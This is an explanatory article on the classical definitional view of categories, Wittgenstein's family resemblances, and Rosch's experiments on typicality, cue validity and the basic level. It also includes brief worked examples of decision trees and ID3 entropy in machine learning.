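# Prototype theory, rule-based categories and prototype-based classifiers in machine learning

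## The classical view of categories as definitions

Prototype theory is a psychological account of how people sort things into categories. It holds that people decide whether something is a bird or a chair by its similarity to a typical case. The theory grew out of experiments that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues ran in the 1970s, and it challenged the older classical view, on which a definition settles what belongs to a category. Machine-learning researchers later built programs that label a new item by comparing it with a few stored cases. They called these cases "prototypes" and hoped that people would find explanations by comparison natural. To judge how much of Rosch's theory these programs carry over, one has to understand the classical view she was arguing against.

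A category is a set of things that people treat as one kind, such as all squares or all bachelors. A concept is what a person grasps when they can tell the category's members from everything else. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, follows the logician Gottlob Frege in distinguishing the things a concept refers to from the properties that determine which things those are, and the classical view is a claim about these properties.

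### Necessary and sufficient conditions

On the classical view, every category has a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership. A necessary condition is one that every member must meet. Having four sides is necessary for being a square, but it is not enough, because a trapezoid also has four sides. A sufficient condition guarantees membership. Being a bachelor is sufficient for being male, though many males are not bachelors.

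In *The Classical View*, the psychologists Smith and Medin (1981) list four defining features of a square: it is a closed figure, it has four sides, its sides are equal in length, and its angles are equal. Without the equal angles, the definition would include every rhombus. Philosophers test proposed definitions by looking for such counterexamples, a method that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* traces to Socrates. A definition can also be too narrow. "A red four-sided regular figure" excludes blue squares, and it would fail even if every square ever drawn had been red, because a definition must cover possible cases as well as actual ones.

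The example of bachelors shows why a definition must cover possible cases as well as actual ones. A bachelor is usually defined as an unmarried male, though most people would add "adult". Suppose, as Smith and Medin do, that no bachelor happens to wear a wedding band. Then "wears no wedding band" is true of every bachelor, just as "unmarried" is, and looking only at actual bachelors would not show which is a condition of being one. Only "unmarried" is, because a bachelor who put on a wedding band would still be a bachelor.

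Written as a formula, with C for the category and F1 to Fn for the features, the view is:

**x is a C if and only if x has F1 and F2 and ... and Fn.**

The formula makes each feature necessary when read from left to right, and makes the features jointly sufficient when read from right to left. Membership is therefore all or none, so a figure with three of the four features of a square is not a square to any degree. All members also belong equally, because each has every feature on the list and the definition gives no other basis for ranking them.

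Both consequences assume that the features themselves are not vague. If a bachelor must be an adult, and there is no exact day on which a boy becomes an adult, then "bachelor" is vague too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers therefore also require that a proper analysis contain no vague concepts.

The classical view also requires defining features to be joined by "and", which rules out definitions that use "or". A strike in baseball, for example, is either a pitch at which the batter swings and misses or one that the umpire calls a strike. Suppose the members of a category are the things that have either F1 and F2 or F1 and F3. F1 is then necessary but not sufficient, while F1 with F2 is sufficient but includes a feature that some members lack. No list of features is therefore both necessary and sufficient. It is unclear how many everyday categories have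 this form. Smith and Medin could think of no obvious case among plants and animals, but they considered the question open.

The classical view has two versions. Psychologists take it to mean that people mentally store a summary description of this form. Many philosophers take it to mean that the conditions state what it is to be a square or a bachelor, regardless of what anyone thinks. Experiments on how people sort things test the psychological version directly, but they bear on the philosophical version only if concepts are mental things, which some of its defenders deny.

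### How Aristotelian the view is

Writers on categories often call the classical view Aristotelian, which is partly accurate. Aristotle defined a species by its genus, the wider kind it belongs to, and its differentiae, the features that distinguish it within that kind. *Aristotle on Definition* (Cohen, 2008) collects the main passages, including the one in which Aristotle says this is the correct form for a definition. For example, human beings belong to the genus animal, and "two-footed" is one of the features that divide animals. A square can be defined the same way, with quadrilateral as the genus and equal sides and equal angles as the differentiae. In the modern version too, the conditions for a narrower category include those for the wider one.

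Aristotle also held that the members of some categories belong to them equally. He writes in *The Categories* that "one man cannot be more man than another," and that anything that meets the definition of a triangle is as triangular as anything else that does. A square is no more a circle than an oblong is, since neither meets the definition. But Aristotle says this only of substances (individual things and their kinds) and shapes. In the same work, he says that most qualities come in degrees, so one white thing can be whiter than another and one person more just than another. The view that all categories have only equal members is therefore broader than Aristotle's.

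In another respect, Aristotle required more of a definition than the modern formula does. In *Topics*, he says that all humans, and only humans, can learn grammar. He would therefore accept that "x is human if and only if x can learn grammar" is true, and the sentence has the form of a classical definition. But he denies that it is a definition, because it states only a "property", something that belongs to humans alone but does not state their essence, or what it is to be human. Requiring the conditions to hold in all possible cases brings the modern formula closer to Aristotle's view, but a difference remains. Every possible three-sided figure has three angles, and every possible three-angled figure has three sides, yet having three sides and having three angles seem to be different features. Aristotle also did not count an explanation of a word as a definition. One can know what "goatstag"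 signifies, but nobody can know what a goatstag is, because there are no goatstags.

Some of Aristotle's contemporaries proposed to define animals by splitting a large group in two, then splitting one of the halves, and so on down to the species. In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle argues that this cannot work because each branch ends in a single final feature, such as cleft-footed, and no single feature expresses what a human being is. He also rejects introducing a new kind of feature partway down, because someone who divides feathered animals into tame and wild has stopped dividing them by their feathers and begun another classification. He proposes instead to define animals by many differentiae, or distinguishing features, from the outset, which is close to the string of "ands" in the modern formula.

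### Rules over eighty-one cards

Experimental psychologists kept the idea that a category is defined by a conjunction of features, but dropped the idea that the features capture an essence. Clark Hull began this work in 1920 with novel visual forms, which let him control exactly which features each member of a category had. The best-known later study is *A Study of Thinking* (Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, 1956). Its opening chapter notes that people can distinguish some seven million colours but get by with a dozen or so colour names. It describes categorising as treating things as equivalent although one can see the difference between them. Unlike Aristotle, it regards the resulting categories as inventions, which people keep because they help with prediction.

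The experimenter laid out 81 cards in a nine-by-nine array. The cards showed every combination of four dimensions with three values each. *Psychological Differentiation and Strategy Choice in Bruner's Concept Attainment Tasks* (Lyle, 1974) lists the dimensions as colour, shape, number of shapes and number of borders. The experimenter had a rule in mind, pointed to one card that fit it, and told the participant what kind of rule to look for. The participant then chose other cards, one at a time, and learned after each choice whether the card fit the rule. The task ended when the participant stated the rule correctly.

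An "and" rule either fixes each dimension at one of its three values or ignores it, so each dimension offers four options. Four dimensions give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations, or 255 without the one that ignores every dimension. After the first card, only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 15 rules remain, because each of the card's four values either belongs to the rule or does not.

Suppose the first card shows three green squares with one border, and the hidden rule is "three green objects". A careful participant changes one dimension at a time:

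| Card chosen | Under the rule? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| three red squares, one border | no | colour matters |
| two green squares, one border | no | number matters |
| three green circles, one border | yes | shape does not matter |
| three green squares, two borders | yes | borders do not matter |

Four choices are enough to identify the rule. Bruner and colleagues called this strategy conservative focusing. Bolder participants changed two dimensions at once. If the new card still fell under the rule, a single choice had ruled out both dimensions; if it did not, they could not tell which of the two was responsible. Others guessed a whole rule and revised it as the answers came in. Hardly anyone kept all fifteen candidates in mind and eliminated them systematically, though this was possible in principle. In a pilot study of 29 people, Lyle found that 16 used a method missing from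 the original list, in which they gathered cards that fell under the rule and looked for what those cards had in common.

Bruner and colleagues also tried "or" rules and rules about relations, and Hampton reports that the "and" rules tended to be the easiest to discover. This is evidence that people readily look for shared features, and perhaps that they expect categories to have them. It is much weaker evidence about everyday categories such as "furniture", because the experimenters had built a definition into the cards and the participants knew its form beforehand, whereas nobody designed "furniture" around a definition. Bruner and colleagues were studying how people search for a rule more than defending the classical view, and they gave one chapter of their book to categories whose features are merely probable.

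### Wittgenstein's games

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) had already questioned whether ordinary words have such definitions. Its remarks on the word "game" became the standard counterexample, and Shawver reproduces them with a commentary in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein tells the reader to look and see whether all games share something, rather than assume that they must. Board games have much in common with card games, though some features drop out and others appear. Not all games involve competition, because patience has one player. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has few other features of games. Smith and Medin add that amusement alone is not enough to make something a game, since whistling is amusing and nobody calls it a game.

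Wittgenstein found overlapping similarities instead. He called them family resemblances, because traits such as build, eye colour and gait recur among relatives without any one trait appearing in all of them. For example, if four items have the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD, any two of them share two features, but no feature belongs to all four. Wittgenstein rejected the reply that the members still have something in common because each has A or B or C or D. He called this playing with words, like saying that something runs through a whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

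Wittgenstein did not think that the missing boundary made the word defective. People can draw one when they have a purpose for it, as lawmakers do when they stipulate a classical definition of a crime. Hampton once served on a London jury that was given a workable definition of this kind. The judge told the jury that receiving stolen goods has three elements: the accused had the property, someone had previously stolen it, and the accused knew this.

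The example of games is a strong but not conclusive argument against the classical view. It shows that the obvious candidate definitions fail, but a less obvious one could still be found. Smith and Medin therefore treat it as an empirical argument based on the slow progress of a research programme. In 1953 the argument lacked any measurement of how people actually use such words, which Rosch's ratings of better and worse examples later supplied.

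### Definitions and decision trees

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that takes a description of an item and returns a label. A learning procedure usually derives the rule for assigning labels from training data, a collection of items whose labels are already known, rather than a programmer writing it by hand. Test accuracy is the share of items the classifier labels correctly in a separate set that the learning procedure did not use.

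Many classifiers represent an item as a point in a feature space, with one coordinate per feature. A loan applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5, both in thousands of dollars, is the point (40, 5). The distance between two points measures how different the applicants are. The usual measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Between (40, 5) and (43, 9), it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The distance depends on the units. If income were in single dollars and savings still in thousands, income would almost entirely determine the distance. The choice of features and scales therefore strongly affects which applicants count as similar.

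The classifier nearest to a definition makes no use of distance. It is the decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a label. An invented lender might use this one:

1. If the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant's income is at least $40,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, approve if savings are at least $20,000, and refuse if not.

Both consequences of the classical formula hold here. Every applicant is either approved or refused, and a person who earns $40,000 is as fully approved as one who earns $400,000. An applicant with no savings and an income of $39,999 is refused, but would be approved with one more dollar of income.

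An applicant with a clean payment record can be approved through either income or savings. The clean record is the only necessary condition, and it is not sufficient. The classical view excludes this "or" structure, so a label has a classical definition only if a single set of conditions leads to it. "Aristotelian" is also an odd name for this kind of decision tree, because it uses the two-way splits that Aristotle rejected.

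The other difference is that the conditions can be learned from examples. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes ID3, a program that builds trees this way. At each step, ID3 picks the test that leaves the labels least mixed, as measured by entropy. For two labels with shares p and q, entropy is −p log₂ p − q log₂ q, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the labels agree. Suppose four of eight past borrowers repaid, so the entropy is 1. Three of the eight had missed a payment, and all three defaulted, while four of the other five repaid. Splitting the borrowers by missed payments gives one group with entropy 0 and another with entropy of about 0.72, for an average, weighted by group size, of about 0.45. If no other test gives a lower average, ID3 puts the question about missed payments at the top of the tree and repeats the procedure within each branch.

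This calculation does not distinguish a condition of membership from a feature that merely accompanies it. If every husband in the training data wears a wedding band and no bachelor does, ID3 gives "unmarried" and "wears no band" the same score. Choosing "wears no band" will lower test accuracy only if the test data include an exception, such as a husband who has taken off his ring.

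## Rosch's evidence for typicality and family resemblance

People readily rank the members of a category by typicality, which is how good an example of the category they judge each member to be. Most would call an orange a better example of a fruit than an olive, and a car a better example of a vehicle than an elevator. The classical view, by contrast, holds that all members belong to a category equally. Rosch and colleagues measured typicality, found that it correlates with many other ways people use categories, and traced much of it to the features that members share.

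### Ratings of better and worse examples

Rosch first studied colours, where people agree that some shades are the clearest cases of red or green. But colour categories probably have a physiological basis, so it was unclear whether categories such as furniture or fruit would show the same pattern. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) gave 209 students the names of 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including furniture, fruit, birds and weapons. The students rated each one from 1, a very good example of what the category name meant to them, to 7, a very poor example or not a member at all. The instructions used dogs to explain that a retriever could be a more "doggy" dog than a Pekinese regardless of which one a person would rather own.

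The rankings were very stable. When Rosch split the students at random into two halves, the average ratings from each half correlated at 0.97 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Ratings by students from the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the best-rated item the top score.

Averages over a hundred people can match closely even when the individuals disagree, so these figures show a stable group ranking rather than unanimity. The instructions also assumed that categories have better and worse members, and people will rate some even numbers as better examples than others although "even" has a strict definition. The ratings are more informative because they match what people do when they aren't asked about good examples.

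People agree least about items of intermediate typicality. In *Natural Categories* (1978), thirty students decided in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about items such as bookends, and often contradicted their own answers from the first session.

### Speed, order and hedges

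Typicality predicts how quickly people can confirm that something belongs to a category. Gruenenfelder (2020), in *The Representation of Coordinate Relations in Lexical Semantic Memory*, showed 24 participants pairs of words such as "carrot – vegetable". They pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether the first word named a member of the category. The words for typical and atypical members did not differ in length or in how common they are. When the false pairs were unrelated, as in "pea – furniture", participants confirmed typical members 296 milliseconds faster than atypical ones (95% confidence interval 199 to 394). Pooled over 92 participants in several experiments, the difference was 291 milliseconds. Accuracy was also higher for typical members (97%) than for atypical ones (87%).

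One explanation is that people compare a carrot's features with those of vegetables and answer "yes" once enough match, which takes longer for an atypical member. If so, more confusing false pairs should make people require more matches, which should slow them most on atypical members. Gruenenfelder found that the gap in response time between typical and atypical members did grow, to 508 milliseconds, when the false pairs named a neighbouring category ("pea – fruit"). But the gap hardly changed when the false pairs named two vegetables ("pea – bean", 263 milliseconds) or reversed the order ("vegetable – pea", 306 milliseconds). Gruenenfelder prefers the explanation that people mostly follow stored links between words, and that typical members have stronger links to the category name. The speed difference is therefore a solid finding, but it does not establish that people compare a carrot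 with a typical vegetable.

In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch reviews several other effects that support the same conclusion. People who list the members of a category tend to name the typical ones first. Young children learn that good examples belong to a category before they learn that poor ones do. The difference in response time between good and poor examples is also far larger in ten-year-olds than in adults.

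Typicality also affects which sentences sound right. It sounds natural to call a penguin "technically" a bird, but odd to say the same of a robin. Linguists call such qualifying words hedges. In a sentence about twenty or so birds twittering on a telephone wire, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence ridiculous. Signers of American Sign Language can express some broad categories by signing a short list of typical members.

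The evidence suggests that how often people meet a category member does not fully explain how typical it is. Rosch and colleagues also taught people artificial categories in which every item appeared equally often, and the more typical items were still easier to learn, quicker to verify and the first to come to mind.

### Counting shared attributes

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) drew on Wittgenstein to explain typicality without appealing to familiarity. They proposed that an item is more typical the more attributes it shares with other members of its category, even if no attribute is common to all of them.

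The first of their six experiments used six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. For each category, they chose 20 items that covered the whole range of Rosch's ratings. The furniture ranged from chair down to telephone, and the weapons from gun down to screwdriver. Each of 400 students received six items, one per category, and had 90 seconds to list the attributes of each, so each item received lists from 20 students. Two judges then removed plainly false attributes and credited items with attributes that were plainly true of them but that students had listed only for other items. The judges could not add attributes of their own.

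The scoring has two steps. Each attribute receives a weight equal to the number of items in the category that have it, from 1 to 20. An item's family-resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. If an item has the attributes a1 to ak, and n(a) is the number of items with attribute a, then:

**score = n(a1) + n(a2) + ... + n(ak).**

An invented category of four pieces of furniture, with three attributes each, shows how this works:

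| Item | Attributes, with their weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| chair | has legs (3), you sit on it (2), wooden (2) | 7 |
| sofa | has legs (3), you sit on it (2), soft (2) | 7 |
| table | has legs (3), wooden (2), flat top (1) | 6 |
| rug | soft (2), lies flat on the floor (1), patterned (1) | 4 |

No attribute belongs to all four items. The chair and the sofa score highest because the other items share more of their attributes, and the rug scores lowest because most of its attributes belong to it alone. In the real data, as in this example, the items had roughly equal numbers of attributes, so typical items did not score higher simply because students listed more attributes for them.

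The chair's score of 7 is also the total number of attributes it shares with each member: three with itself, two with the sofa, two with the table and none with the rug. A high score can therefore mean that an item fits a summary of the category's common attributes, or that it resembles many of the individual members. Both comparisons give the same score, so the experiment cannot show which one people make, if they make either. Rosch and Mervis presented family resemblance as a description of how categories are structured and did not specify the mental process.

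They ranked the 20 items in each category by score and by typicality and compared the rankings. They also counted how many attributes all of the five most typical items had in common, and did the same for the five least typical:

| Category | Correlation of score with typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical | Attributes shared by the five least typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
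| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

These correlations are very high, given that the ratings and attribute lists came from different students. They also do not depend on the exact weights. The basic score treats the step from one item to two as equal to the step from 18 to 19, which may not match how people weigh attributes. Rosch and Mervis repeated the analysis with the logarithm of each weight, which makes the later steps count for less, and obtained correlations from 0.84 to 0.93.

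The lists also contain few attributes that could define a category, as the classical view requires. Four of the categories had a single attribute that all 20 items shared, and two had none. Three of the four shared attributes were also true of many things outside the category, so they could not define it. For example, "you eat it" applies to every fruit, but also to bread. As with Wittgenstein's games, a less obvious definition could still exist, since students who write for ninety seconds may miss a feature that is abstract or hard to put into words.

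Many people who heard about these results refused to believe them. They felt sure that all furniture has many features in common, even when they could not name one that survived a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis explain this conviction by the number of features that the five most typical members of a category share. Someone who hears "vehicle" thinks of cars, trucks and buses, which have a great deal in common. The mistake is to assume that skates and elevators, which rarely come to mind, share those features too. Rosch and Mervis suggest that this illusion may be why definitions by necessary and sufficient conditions seem so reasonable.

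The same structure appeared in similarity ratings, which did not rely on listed attributes. For five of the categories, other students rated how similar each pair of items was, and a computer program turned the ratings into a map that placed similar items close together. Items with higher family-resemblance scores lay nearer the centre of the map, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.95. Typicality can thus be represented naturally as closeness to the centre of a feature space, although the dimensions of these maps were hard to interpret.

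### Contrasting categories and letter strings

Rosch and Mervis hypothesized that typical members of a category share many attributes with other members and few with neighbouring categories. To test the second part, they first needed to know which categories people see as neighbours. Students could not answer this consistently for furniture or fruit, but they could for narrower categories such as chairs. Something that is very close to a chair but not one is probably a sofa, a stool or a cushion.

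The researchers used 15 pictures of chairs and 15 of cars, and counted how many of each picture's attributes students had also listed for neighbouring categories. More typical pictures shared fewer attributes with those categories, with correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars, whose neighbours were trucks, buses and motorcycles. Within categories, more typical pictures had greater family resemblance, as had been found with words. Across six kinds of object, this correlation ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars.

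All of this is correlation. People have known about chairs for years, and some other property of good chairs might explain both their typicality and their shared attributes. Rosch and Mervis therefore built categories from meaningless strings of letters, so that they controlled which strings resembled which. One category consisted of these six:

JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

Each string drops one letter of the string before it and adds a new one. M and Q each occur in five of the six strings, J and S each occur in only one, and no letter occurs in all six. The two middle strings score 21 by the method used for the furniture, their neighbours 19 and the outer two 15. The learners did not see this pattern, because the experimenters scrambled the letters within each string and gave every learner a different set of letters.

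The learners had to tell these strings from a second category that shared no letters with the first. They practised until they made no errors, went on for fifteen more trials at speed, and finally ranked the strings by how well each fitted their idea of the category. On this scale a higher number means a better example:

| Strings | Errors while learning | Response time after practice | Typicality |
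|---|---|---|---|
| two middle strings | 2.8 | 560 ms | 5.0 |
| their neighbours | 4.4 | 617 ms | 3.4 |
| two outer strings | 5.5 | 692 ms | 2.1 |

A category with a different, lopsided pattern of overlap gave even larger differences. In a control category, all six strings had the same score of 12, and they did not differ reliably on any of the three measures. Family resemblance therefore does not guarantee that a category has better and worse members. Differences in typicality arise when some members share more with the rest of the category than others do. In the earlier example of ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD, each item scores 9, so none should seem more typical than the rest.

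Because the experimenters chose which letters overlapped, this is good evidence that overlap causes typicality. But Rosch and Mervis acknowledge that learners see letters shared by many strings more often, so the experiment does not separate the effect of resembling many members from the effect of repeated exposure to a few letters.

In a further experiment, new students learned the same control strings, but the contrasting category now shared some of their letters. The overlap ranged from none of a string's five letters to all five. Errors rose from 7.1 for the strings with the least overlap to 12.6 for those with the most, response times rose from 909 to 1,125 milliseconds, and typicality fell from 5.3 to 1.8. Since the strings themselves had not changed, an item's typicality must depend partly on what its category is contrasted with.

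### Cue validity and the basic level

Cue validity combines both halves of the hypothesis in one number. A feature's cue validity for a category is the probability that an item with the feature belongs to that category. It equals the number of category members with the feature divided by the number of all items with the feature.

In an invented house, there are 10 kitchen chairs, 10 armchairs, 5 sofas, 15 tables and 10 potted plants. Only the chairs and sofas have seats, so 20 of the 25 things with seats are chairs. The cue validity of "has a seat" for the category "chair" is therefore 20/25 = 0.8, whereas the probability that a chair has a seat is 1. A feature has high cue validity when many members of the category have it and few non-members do. Rosch and Mervis conclude that typical members are the ones whose attributes have the highest total cue validity.

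Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, applied the idea to whole categories. The same object is a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, but people usually call it a chair. The researchers call this middle level the basic level. They define the cue validity of a category as the sum of the cue validities of its attributes, and argue that this sum is greatest at the basic level. In the invented house, counting for each category only the attributes that all its members have, the sums are:

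| Attribute | Furniture | Chair | Kitchen chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| stands on the floor | 40/50 = 0.8 | 20/50 = 0.4 | 10/50 = 0.2 |
| has a seat | – | 20/25 = 0.8 | 10/25 = 0.4 |
| has a back | – | 20/25 = 0.8 | 10/25 = 0.4 |
| seats one person | – | 20/20 = 1.0 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| bare wood | – | – | 10/25 = 0.4 |
| **Sum** | **0.8** | **3.0** | **1.9** |

"Furniture" does badly because its members have so little in common. "Kitchen chair" does badly because armchairs have most of the same attributes.

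The result depends on leaving out attributes that only some members have. If these attributes were counted, "has a seat" would have a cue validity of 1 for furniture, because everything in the house with a seat is furniture. The three attributes below it in the table would also have a cue validity of 1, and furniture would have the highest score, 4.8. In general, a wider category would score at least as high as any narrower category within it, because it contains all the same members. Rosch and colleagues concede in a footnote that their sum is not a true probability, and say they mean it to capture whether a category has any common cues and whether those cues are misleading. The formula is therefore best taken as a summary of the idea, and the evidence for the basic level comes from the experiments.

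When students listed attributes, they agreed on 3 for furniture, an average of 9.0 for chair, table and lamp, and 10.3 for narrower kinds such as kitchen chair. Most of the shared attributes therefore appear at the level of chair, and narrower kinds add few. Descriptions of how people move when they use the objects followed the same pattern, with 1 shared movement for furniture, 11.7 at the level of chair and 12.3 below it. The researchers also traced the outlines of objects and averaged them in pairs. Students could name the object in 78% of the averages that combined two things of the same basic kind, such as two chairs. They could recognise an average of two different kinds as furniture or clothing no better than chance, unless one of the original objects could still be made out.

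The basic level also comes first in perception. Students who heard a name and then saw a picture took 535 milliseconds to confirm a basic-level name such as "chair", 591 for "furniture" and 659 for "living-room chair". The basic level seems to come first in childhood too. Shown three pictures, three-year-olds picked the two of the same kind 99% of the time when the pair shared a basic-level category, such as two cats, and 55% of the time when it shared only a broader one, such as two different vehicles or two different animals. Guessing would give 33%. The children were not simply matching names, because they could correctly name only 65% of the basic-level pairs they had sorted.

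Rosch and colleagues expected the basic level for living things to be maple, trout or sparrow, based on work on plant and animal names in other cultures. For their students, it was instead tree, fish and bird. Students who know little about trout cannot list much that sets a trout apart from a bass, and the researchers wondered whether a fish expert would have placed the basic level lower. If so, the basic level depends on what people know as well as on what the objects are like.

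### Cognitive economy and the structure of the perceived world

Rosch later drew these findings together under two principles. Her chapter opens with Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Chinese encyclopedia, which divides animals into kinds such as stray dogs, those that belong to the emperor and those that resemble flies from a distance. No culture sorts animals like this, and the two principles are meant to explain why.

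The first principle is cognitive economy, which holds that categories should provide as much information as possible for as little mental effort as possible. These aims conflict. Very wide categories are few and easy to keep track of, but they allow almost no predictions about their members. Narrower categories allow more predictions, but if they are very narrow, there are far too many of them.

The second principle is that the perceived world has structure. Certain attributes tend to occur together, so an animal with feathers is much more likely to have wings than an animal with fur is. The cards in *A Study of Thinking* lacked this structure. A green figure was as likely to be a circle as a square, and no way of dividing the cards was more natural than another.

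Together the principles account for both the basic level and typicality. The basic level, that of chairs and cars, is the best compromise between wide and narrow categories because it is the widest level at which members still share a bundle of attributes. Categories at the same level often have blurred boundaries, but people can still keep them apart by thinking of each in terms of its clearest cases. These are the members with the most attributes of their own category and the fewest of neighbouring categories. Rosch intended this as an account of the categories in a culture, and warned that facts about typicality do not by themselves show how a mind stores or uses a category.

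By 1978 she also had doubts about the attributes. She had at first assumed that they existed in the world and that anyone with the right senses could perceive them. But some of those on her students' lists made sense only to people who already had the category. Nobody would pick out a "seat" without knowing what chairs are for. A piano is "large" for a piece of furniture but small beside a building, and "you eat on it" is true of a table only given what people do at tables. If categories help to determine which attributes people notice, the high correlations for everyday objects may arise partly because people who already know what a good chair is list the attributes that make it one. The letter strings don't have this problem, because the students knew the letters before they learned either category.

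## Whether graded typicality refutes definitions

In psychology, typicality became the most influential argument against the classical view, according to Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*. In outline, the argument is:

1. If people represent a category by a definition, they treat all its members as equal.
2. People judge some members to be better examples than others.
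3. Therefore, people do not represent the category by a definition.

The two premises are about different things. A definition makes members equal only in that each fully belongs to the category. They can still differ in how familiar they are, or in how useful they are for explaining the category to a child. A huge pink square is as much a square as a small black one, even if it would be a worse textbook illustration. The conclusion follows only if typicality ratings measure degrees of membership.

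### Better and worse even numbers

In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested the argument on categories whose definitions people know. They compared odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures with four categories from the earlier research (sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables). In the first experiment, people rated how good an example each item was of its category. In the second, people confirmed as quickly as they could that an item belonged to its category. In the third, a new group said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree, then rated the items as in the first experiment.

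The well-defined categories showed the same pattern as fruit in both the ratings and the response times. For example, people rated 8 a better example of an even number than 34 and were quicker to confirm that 8 is even. In the third experiment, everyone said that a number is either even or not, but they still tended to rate 8 above 34. Many also said that fruit is an all-or-none category.

If graded typicality ratings showed that a concept has no definition, people would have no definition of "even number". They do have one, so graded ratings are compatible with a definition. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a method which gives the same result for fruit and for plane figures cannot reveal the structure of either. Laurence and Margolis think this conclusion is too strong, because people may have a prototype of an even number as well as the rule, and the ratings may reflect the prototype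 without implying that some numbers are more even than others.

The ratings may also measure different things in different categories, because people who have to rank examples will use whatever basis is available. As Hampton notes in *Concepts as Prototypes*, John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, but presumably not because it is more similar to other names. *Middle School Students' and Mathematicians' Judgments of Mathematical Typicality* (Walkington, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about triangles. Adults are more willing to call a shape a triangle if it is equilateral than if its sides are all unequal. But equilateral triangles have many properties that other triangles lack, so they are a poor guide to triangles in general. Mathematicians in the study distinguished how common a shape is in everyday life from how well its properties generalise, whereas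 middle-school students mostly did not.

Familiarity therefore probably explains much of the typicality of numbers and shapes, but it does not seem to explain that of birds. Hampton compared typical birds, such as the nightingale and the dove, with atypical ones, such as the ostrich and the emu. People rated the two groups as equally familiar and named them equally often when listing birds. They still responded faster to the typical birds, and this advantage grew when the false pairs were confusing ones such as "bat – bird". People also responded faster to birds that are named often, but that advantage did not grow. This is evidence against explaining the whole effect by stored links between words, as Gruenenfelder prefers to do.

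In another of Hampton's studies, people's ratings of a goose correlated more strongly with their ratings of a turkey, which resembles it, than with their ratings of a pelican. This would be expected if people weight particular features differently. Larochelle, Richard and Soulières (2000), in *What some effects might not be*, re-examined the response times for well-defined categories, and Hampton cites their work as evidence that typicality effects in these categories differ from those in others.

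Typicality can still count against the classical view if that view fails to explain it. Smith and Medin suggested that people check an item's features one at a time and that atypical members have more features to check. Laurence and Margolis find three faults with this explanation. First, people usually list fewer features for atypical members. Second, it implies that people should take longer to deny that a chicken is a fish than to deny that a robin is a fish, but they do not. Third, the features that go with being a typical bird, such as flying and singing, are not necessary for being a bird, so they cannot be part of the definition. Definitions are therefore compatible with typicality but do little to explain it.

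### A defining core and a quick test

Defenders of definitions responded by dividing a concept into two parts, a core and an identification procedure. The core states the conditions of membership, and people consult it when they have time to think. The identification procedure is a quick test based on features that are easy to notice and usually reliable. For example, the core of "grandmother" is being the mother of a parent. The quick test might use grey hair, glasses and a fondness for baking, which would miss Whoopi Goldberg, who is a grandmother.

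This account fits the results for even numbers well. The core explains why people say membership is all or none, and the identification procedure explains why they recognise some even numbers faster than others. Armstrong and colleagues outlined a theory of this kind, though they doubted that lists of features could describe concepts in general.

The account also implies that people who know a rule and have time to apply it should get the answer right. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (Lupyan, 2013) found that educated adults often do not. Some classified 798 as odd, and many rejected triangles with three unequal sides. They made these mistakes without time pressure, even when they could state the full rule. A sizeable minority also believed that 400 is more even than 798, which conflicts with the unanimous answer that Armstrong and colleagues obtained.

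UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013) describes a task about a contest open only to grandmothers, in which every entrant had the same chance of winning. People tended to think a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild. Lupyan concludes that people only approximate rules and never fully ignore the details of a particular case.

These results weaken the claim that people rely on the core whenever they have time, but they do not show that the core is missing. Someone who calls 798 odd is wrong by a standard they accept, and pointing to the last digit would be enough to correct them. The definition therefore determines which answer is correct, even if a different process often produces the answer.

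The more serious difficulty is that nobody has found a defining core for most everyday categories. Adding a quick test to the concept of furniture does not supply one. People also do not need a correct definition to think about a category. Laurence and Margolis use the example of smallpox, which people once attributed to evil spirits or bad blood. Those people were wrong about smallpox, so their word must have referred to the same disease as ours, even though none of their beliefs could have correctly defined it.

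### Disagreement about what belongs

For many words, people are unsure about membership itself, and this is a better argument against definitions than typicality is. In *Natural categories*, people disagreed about whether bookends are furniture. McCloskey and Glucksberg had asked them only to say whether each item belonged, not to grade it, and a separate group of 24 students rated typicality. Hampton reports that people changed their answers to items of middling typicality as much as 25% of the time between the two sessions.

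Koriat and Sorka (2017) emphasise that such judgments, though unstable in this way, also show a great deal of agreement and consistency. Bookends are a problem for the classical view because they have no feature that settles whether they are furniture, as the last digit settles whether a number is even.

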